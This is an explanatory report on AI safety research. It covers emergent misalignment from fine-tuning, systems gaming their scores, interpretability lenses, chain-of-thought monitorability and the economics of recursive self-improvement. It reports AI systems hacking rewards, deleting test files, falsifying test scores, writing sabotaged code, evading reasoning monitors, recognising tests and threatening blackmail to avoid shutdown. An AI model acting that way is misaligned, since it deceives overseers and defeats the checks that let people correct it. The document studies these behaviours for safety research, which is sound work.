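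When the Nature paper appeared, it was unclear why this should spread so widely, according to Nature Asia. Later work offers a partial answer. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different narrow subjects changed models in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that training produces the broad fault because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. A plausible explanation is that a model that misbehaves only in code must learn both to misbehave and to limit the misbehaviour to code, while general misbehaviour fits the examples just as well and requires learning only the first.

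Zhao and colleagues saw a harmless version of this problem. They taught small models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Trained on the same data, most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on a test that distinguished the two, while some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. When training examples fit more than one rule, the person who wrote them can't choose which rule the model learns.

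### How firm the effect is and how sharply it sets in

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave misaligned answers 0% of the time before fine-tuning on risky financial data and 40.7% of the time afterwards. Its score on a separate test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

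Such rates are hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the rates depend on the questions, the judge that marks the answers and the cut-offs for counting an answer as misaligned. Some tests also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues and colleagues applied 13 fine-tuning datasets to 8 models and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A strict cut-off can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse, the same problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found with abilities.

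*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. Narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment in its experiments, but seemingly minor features of the training data changed the result a great deal. At first, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent effect came from differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could again move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The fault is real on this evidence, but its size in one experiment does not reliably predict its size in another.

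Some evidence suggests that the fault sets in sharply. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a study by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which models of several families and sizes learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps. The study used a simplified form of fine-tuning that makes the change easier to follow. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked, so the peak could serve as an early warning. That warning may not be dependable, because *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the fault.

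An ability or fault that appears suddenly during fine-tuning is less alarming than one that appears after release, because the developer can go back to a version saved before the change. That only helps if someone tests the model on subjects other than the one it is learning.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose. The same fault can arise without such examples when a model learns reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, as the coding agent did when it deleted the log markers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training that companies use for their products. *Knowingly Wrong* also cites Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in whose work the misalignment arose from rewards with no harmful content.

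These are the results on faults that bear most directly on the argument about unforeseen danger, because imperfect scores are a common problem in AI development. As with the self-changing agents, the harm was a side effect of guided change, not a gain in ability, and similar training can produce it again.

Some remedies make the fault harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied three: mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. The models then did well on general tests of misalignment but still misbehaved when a request resembled the original training data. A developer who relied on the general tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

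## Attempts to explain evolved and trained systems

People who say that AI developers do not understand their systems may mean that the developers do not know how a system came about, cannot predict what it will do, or cannot explain how it works inside. A maker can easily have one kind of understanding without the others. A grower who breeds a sweeter apple knows every cross that led to it and can predict how next year's fruit will taste, but may know nothing about the chemistry that makes it sweet. Premise 2 is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies which kind of understanding is missing.

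### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a working device that he could only partly explain. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. In a corner of 10 by 10 cells, 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

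The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the task.

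Thompson began with 50 random settings. A program loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts, five of each of two tones, and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The best setting survived unchanged. Offspring of the better scorers replaced the other 49, often recombined from two parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. At about five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

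The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by generation 4,100 the last stray spikes were gone. Thompson stresses that even very small improvements raised the score. Earlier attempts had failed when the score depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a cut-off, much as the Avida populations failed when only EQU earned a bonus.

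Thompson then tried to find out how the final circuit worked. He traced every path by which a cell could send a signal to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells. Next, a program fixed the output of one randomly chosen cell after another at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. In one case it performed much worse, although no other cell used the fixed value. Thompson thought that such cells probably affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

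A human designer divides a circuit into parts and limits how they affect one another, so that people can understand each part separately. Thompson's score rewarded only the output, so nothing favoured a layout that people could follow. Gradient training likewise rewards a low loss, not a tidy arrangement of weights. According to Discover, Inman Harvey, whose theory guided Thompson's choice of mutation rate, believes that one can't analyse how evolved robots work. That seems too strong, because Thompson partly analysed his evolved circuit.

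Thompson could predict the circuit's behaviour better than he could explain it, but only by measuring it. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When he heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered a small fraction of the time. When he moved the best circuit to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two are exactly alike, but he did not test this in the experiment.

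Retellings have exaggerated how much Thompson's circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's own measurements show that it performed only slightly worse outside its original conditions.

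### When makers predict wrongly

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts of computer evolution that surprised the people running it. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they evolved to be tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over.

In another case, a program called GenProg evolved repairs to faulty software. It scored each candidate program by how close its output came to the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores. From the scores alone, this would have looked like a jump in ability, but the programs were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and without them the test gave full marks to it and the others.

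The experimenters knew exactly how these systems had come about, and could explain the results once they looked at what the programs did. They failed to predict the results because programs could score well in ways they had not realised. The stories are evidence that this happens to competent people, but not of how often, because the organisers asked for surprising stories on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

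### Features and circuits in language models

A language model is vastly larger than Thompson's circuit, but researchers can record every number inside it and change any of them, whereas Thompson could only guess at the electrical effects between his circuit's cells.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as a country or a closing bracket. A circuit is a set of features that influence one another as the model produces an answer.

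*Circuit Tracing*, a paper Anthropic published in 2025, describes a method for finding circuits. The researchers replace part of the model with a substitute trained to give nearly the same results using features that people can label. They run this version on one prompt, calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph. To check the graph, they suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

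Each graph covers a single prompt and describes the substitute, which only approximates the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps. Anthropic's researchers reported that year that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the share could well differ in ordinary use.

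### Words that a model does not write

A newer method is cheaper because it needs no substitute. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model more likely to use a particular word at some later point, whether or not it ever does. Leaving out some rescaling, their "Jacobian lens" is

scores for all words = U × J × h

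Here h is the activity at one layer. J is a table of how much a small change in h changes the model's final layer, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. U is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into words. The highest-scoring words form a short list that a person can read.

In one test, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the model's calculation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which showed that it was using the pattern to work out its answer.

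Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that the lens can describe. To test whether it has a special role, they split the activity for a concept into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and replaced part of its activity for that item with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

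The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity. A small part of the activity can matter a great deal, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a model without its J-space still writes fluently and picks facts out of a passage, but its success at reasoning in several steps falls almost to zero.

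The lens can also reveal misbehaviour. It showed the word "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a file of test scores during a pre-release audit. It also showed "secretly" and "fraud" in another model, which Anthropic had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, even when the code looked unremarkable. This second test is easier than a real search because the researchers knew what they had planted, and single words are much harder to interpret without that knowledge.

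Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a harmful plan. They cannot make sense of some of the word lists and have not measured how often this happens. The lens also misses ideas that have no single-word name, and well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but went on writing fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might be just as hard to see.

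### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which also gives developers a much simpler source of explanations. This "chain of thought" may be incomplete, since a model can work out intermediate steps without writing them down, but a person or another program can read it, which has made monitoring far easier than relying on the model's activity alone.

Models' written reasoning may be becoming a less useful source. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding a coded message in ordinary text.

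These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, so they show its capabilities rather than its usual behaviour. OpenAI rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning would also get fewer flags, and the improvement would look larger than it was. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning.

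Astra also uses a "looped" design, in which the model can pass its activity through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so more of its reasoning could happen without text. The AI safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable. Companies have a reason to adopt the looped design because it is more efficient.

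### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, gives some reason to doubt that developers know even how they made a system, though they can keep a copy of all its training data.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although no animal appears in the fine-tuning data.

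The teacher and the student must both come from the same original model. A likely reason is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Training a student with the same starting weights to reproduce that pattern can also make it more likely to mention cats. The numbers would have no such connection with cats in a model with different weights.

This matters when AI models produce training data for their successors. A developer could check every line of that data for bias or bad advice and find nothing, because the trait is not in the meaning of the text. A successor that starts from fresh random weights should be safe from the effect. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes several models from one original and trains one on another's output.

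Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. It weakened or vanished if the correction was too simple or too complex, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. In one case, the teacher's trait was a love of wolves, and the student trained under an instruction stating that it was ChatGPT. Under the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. The figure was 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% when the instruction correctly stated that the model was Qwen.

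These results make it less likely that traits pass unnoticed through a series of full-scale models, but they do not rule it out. The experiments used small models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies there because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The dependence on context is also only partly reassuring, because a tester who began with the wrong instruction would have concluded that the student had no special preference for wolves.

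### From opacity to danger

A system can be hard to explain and still be harmless, as Thompson's circuit is. GenProg's deletion of the files was easy to explain, but it damaged the experiment. Not being able to explain a system matters because it removes one way of finding a danger before it does harm. How much this matters depends on what other ways there are.

If engineers have time to read edits to a scaffold carefully, they can catch dangerous ones, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of its log markers. But for changes to the weights, developers have to rely on tests and on partial methods like the Jacobian lens.

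Medicine offers the best precedent for relying on tests without an explanation. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate exactly how they work. From trials and long experience, doctors can predict what a dose will do in patients similar to those already treated, which is enough to make the drugs useful and reasonably safe. By analogy, a developer who has tested a model thoroughly might release it without being able to explain it.

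The analogy is weak because a drug does not react to being in a trial, whereas evolved programs can react to being tested, even without foresight. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to copy quickly only some of the time, which gave them a good chance of passing.

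Language models can react to a test more directly, by recognising it. In one Anthropic scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them may have disturbed more than the model's suspicion, and the scenario is contrived. Still, the good result probably depended in part on the model recognising the test, so it is a poor guide to what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

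Ofria solved his problem by measuring copying rates where the organisms actually lived and removing any that outpaced their ancestors. Regulators do something similar when they collect reports of side effects after approving a drug. Such monitoring can catch what a trial missed, but only after the system is in use, so it works best when the first failures are small enough to correct.

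## Theory of self-improvement: when the process would sustain itself

Developers can correct a fault in a released system only if they have time before its successor arrives. If AI improvement became self-sustaining, that time would shrink with every generation, even without new staff or computers. Whether AI development can reach that point depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

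### The feedback equation

Let S stand for software quality, meaning how much useful work an AI system does with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose that AI does the research and that the number of chips stays the same. When S rises by 1%, the extra research effort raises the percentage growth rate of S by g%, and the greater difficulty of the next idea lowers it by h%. With ε = g − h, the basic model is

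dS/dt = kS^(1+ε)

Here dS/dt is how fast S rises, and k sets the starting pace. If ε is zero, S grows by the same percentage every year. Otherwise, each doubling of S multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long.

| ε | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
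| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

With ε = 0.2, each doubling is 13% shorter than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, about 7.7 times the first, so in this idealised model S becomes infinite within eight years. With ε = −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing unless people add researchers or chips.

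*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion, two things the table might seem to equate. A self-sustaining acceleration requires only that ε is above zero at the moment. An intelligence explosion, which the paper defines as ability becoming infinite in a finite time, would require ε to stay above zero.

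### What stops the runaway

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a limit that the equation leaves out must end any runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds two such limits. It uses the ratio of gain to difficulty, R = g/h, where g counts only the gains that survive review, testing and training to reach the next system. R is above 1 exactly when ε is above zero, and it plays the same role as the average number of neutrons in Turing's atomic pile.

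One of Burtsev's limits is delay, because an improvement speeds up research only once developers have built it into a working successor. If g = 0.6 and h = 0.4, then ε = 0.2 and R = 1.5. If a successor takes six months to build and test, each six-month cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most 1.5, however fast the research goes in between. The doubling times therefore cannot shrink to zero unless the cycle time does too.

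The other limit is that any one line of research can yield only so much progress. In Burtsev's simplest version, h equals β/(X − x), where x is the progress made so far, X is the most that the current approach can yield, and β sets how steeply the difficulty rises. With X = 1 and β = 2, h is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway mark and 20 at the nine-tenths mark. If g stays at 5, R is 2.5, 1.25 and 0.25 at those points. The acceleration ends at the 60% mark. A new approach could raise X and start the acceleration again.

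The sign of ε still matters because it greatly changes the pace of improvement long before any limit applies. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the table, that takes under six years with ε = 0.2 and more than 20 years with ε = −0.2. Nobody knows how far today's software is from its limits, so a temporary acceleration could end after one doubling or after ten.

### From return curves to estimates

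The dispute about the sign predates the models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made the fullest early case that the question deserves serious study. According to MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), earlier writers had proposed formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic growth, but hardly anyone had dealt formally with Good's thesis.

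Yudkowsky's 93-page report discusses evidence about the returns to intelligence from human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the history of chess programs, and examines why people draw opposite conclusions from the same history. He proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much further improvement a given investment in intelligence produces, so that historical evidence could rule some curves out. This was good advice, because the historical cases, such as chess programs that improved for decades but did not write their own successors, are only loosely comparable with AI that does AI research.

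Economists have since measured such returns for ordinary technologies. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more researchers. Past discoveries did not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to speed up without those added researchers. Estimates for software and AI algorithms, including a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, suggest the same is true there unless some other feedback helps.

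Eth and Davidson nonetheless argue that fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through software progress alone, as Davidson and Houlden recall in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their argument is compatible with the historical estimates, which describe research by people, whose number does not rise when software improves. Once AI does the research, better software also increases the number and quality of researchers, which adds the term g to the sum. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up model also accounts for limits on how far software can improve and for diminishing returns to parallel labour, since a thousand copies of one researcher do less than a thousand times the work.

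Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort from abler AI × rise in ability from better algorithms

Self-improvement would sustain itself if the product of three quantities exceeded 1. The first is the return to research, which is set at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the proportion by which each extra point of ability, measured on Epoch AI's combined index, raises research effort. The third is how much ability rises as algorithms become more efficient, which comes out at about 6.5 on the index's scale. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus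 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how close companies are to self-sustaining improvement, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point. The product is about 0.6, so the economists judge that the feedback does not yet sustain itself.

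The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that it is very likely too high. Coding is also only part of research. Both facts strengthen their conclusion. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The bar is just as uncertain. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in effort, that would lower the bar to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Another cited estimate, of 2.5-fold, would raise the bar to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort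 is growing faster but progress is not, the return to research is lower and the bar is higher. METR calls the calibration "very loose", and its two researchers on the project say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Partial automation and computing power

The basic model assumes that AI can help with all the research. If it can help with only part, the remaining work soon limits progress. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that process cannot bring it below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI works through the part it is good at, then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

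*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several well-known researchers have remarked that AI agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. A robot with a short reach clears the lower branches quickly and then adds little. Rapid progress in an agent's first month is therefore weak evidence about its progress in the second year, although each new model may find improvements that earlier ones could not.

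Experiments also need computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed, ten times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments with more thought, for instance by picking the informative ones and running them at a small scale.

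In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily AI companies substitute computing for labour, and labour for computing, when their relative price changes. If companies readily swap one for the other, a shortage of chips need not stop the self-improvement feedback loop. They fitted two versions of their model to records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but in a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

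Some better algorithms show their value only in larger models. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe,

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until somebody buys more chips. Real algorithms are not this extreme, but research that they cite finds progress of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at a small one. An estimate of ε from years when computing power grew quickly may therefore be too high for a process that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

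In practice, the stock of chips and data is not fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more of both, and this second loop can make up for a weak first one. It is slower because factories and power stations take years to build, and it also depends on public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

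### Objections to recursive self-improvement

A common objection is that intelligence cannot speed up physical processes. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic accept much of this in a post quoted in Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), where they write that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The objection is strong when applied to AI's effects on medicine and industry, but weaker against the self-improvement feedback loop, because most experiments in AI research run on computers and finish in hours or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could improve ever faster while the wider economy hardly changed, if AI got better at research on algorithms but not at other work. Hardware and the supply of data are more serious limits, since both are inputs to the research.

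Salvaggio argues that any loop of self-improvement needs a signal that can replace human judgement, and that such signals exist mainly for tasks a computer can mark. Without outside correction, copies of one model that work together tend to settle on the same few ideas, because they share the same training. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but made poor use of feedback and stuck to approaches that had clearly failed.

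Burtsev answers the question about the self by treating the whole research system, including its people, computers and tests, as the thing that improves. Such a system can pass the self-sustaining point while people still choose the hypotheses, if AI speeds up enough of the other work. This answers Salvaggio's point about definitions but not his practical point. If people must supply the judgement, their time becomes the scarce input, and ε will fall as the other steps get faster. The lack of variety seems easier to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of weaker agents to maintain variety, and it did much better with the archive than without it.

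Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, objects that nobody has a clear framework for what would follow if recursive self-improvement succeeded, though he does not argue that it will fail. He distinguishes three outcomes: a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots for reasons people can follow, and AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding. Safeguards suited to the mildest outcome, such as better computer security, would do little in the others. The feedback equation does not help here because it describes how fast S rises, not what a system with a high S would do.

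A popular reply is to have AI do the safety research as well. Conitzer thinks some help of this kind is sensible, but if the research were fully automated, building the AI that does it would be the last safety work people do. They would have to build that AI correctly without understanding the situations it must handle.

He also analyses how two developers each decide whether to begin the process. Beginning is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and each process causes expected damage r to both developers.

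| Expected damage r | If the two risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both begin, and both gain | Both begin, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Both begin, though both would be better off if neither did | Both begin, and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither begins | Either both begin or neither does |

People often describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, the case in the middle row on the left. Conitzer shows that this holds only when the risk, r in his model, is between 0.5 and 1. If the risk is greater and a second process adds nothing to it, a developer has no reason to hold back once the other has begun, but neither has a reason to begin first. An agreement to hold back should then be easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma. The model leaves out any loss from falling behind a rival, which may be what companies and governments fear most.

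### What experts expect

Forecasts about self-improvement are hard to compare because people use the term for different things. METR notes that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others only to feedback that speeds up growth, and others only to a process that runs without people. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint that grades AI systems from Level 1, where people lead most of the development, to Level 5. A system could reach the top of such a scale while ε is still below zero. It would build its successors unaided, but each would take longer to build than the last.

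In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. This outcome can be measured, but a surge of investment could also cause a threefold speed-up, and the forecasts predate most of the evidence in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of an AI company, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. That forecast is about autonomy and implies little about acceleration.

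Academics also disagree about how new the process is. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Researchers such as Karpathy have also tried to get AI models to train and improve new ones, but Thickstun thinks this has brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He says fully autonomous self-improvement is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

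Conitzer's account of a safety conference in October 2026 suggests that agreement about the danger can hide disagreement about its nature. His working group had to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and withdrew. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The members were sceptics at an AI safety event, so their alarm does not show what others in the field think, but even this like-minded group had very different futures in mind.

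### Crossing the point without a jump

None of these models involves random mutation, and a company could pass the self-sustaining point through ordinary, deliberate, well-understood improvements. Suppose AI takes over a little more of the research every month, and the gain in research effort per index point gradually rises from 9% to 16%. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback becomes self-sustaining somewhere in that range, even though no single change was remarkable.

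The crossing would also be very hard to detect. If ε rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the doubling after a 12-month doubling takes 11.6 months instead of 12.4. A delayed delivery of chips could easily hide a difference of that size. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion from his own model, in which the rate of amplification passes smoothly through zero. Fast progress is also poor evidence of a crossing, because more money and staff speed up research on either side of the point. METR's later estimate, reported by Salvaggio, that AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's progress therefore does not establish which side the company is on.

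Measurements at one company could miss the point at which improvement becomes self-sustaining. Suppose that at each of two companies, an improvement leads on average to 0.7 further improvements of the same size in-house and 0.4 at the rival, which copies published methods and hires away staff. Each company alone is below the critical value of 1, but the two together reach 1.1. Applying Burtsev's model therefore requires figures from the whole industry on how much each generation of AI adds to the next and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish similar data, starting with how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

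## Observations inside AI companies: how much AI builds AI

Companies publish little of the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, but Anthropic has let outsiders study its own. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, the non-profit whose researchers worked with the economists, used the company's internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far on premise 1, although readers cannot check most of the information it uses.

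### What METR measured and what it inferred

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary from Bot Mutiny. METR's list of what the team could see, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, included test scores for unreleased models, past figures on training efficiency, staff numbers, computing power, code output and spending on AI agents. The team also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

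METR's main findings differ a good deal in how directly the data support them:

| Finding | Basis | METR's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on a combined index 1.9 times as fast as before | Scores of released and unreleased models | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up | Data on computing power | Confident |
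| The models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | The index, other internal data and judgement | Would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Judgement | Very uncertain |
| No serious bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | Internal data and judgement | Not confident |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's. A rate 1.9 times the old one means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices. The wider range for the overall estimate, 1.3 to 3, covers the answers that would not surprise the team, though some of its members disagreed. Mowshowitz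 mislabels this range as a statistical interval.
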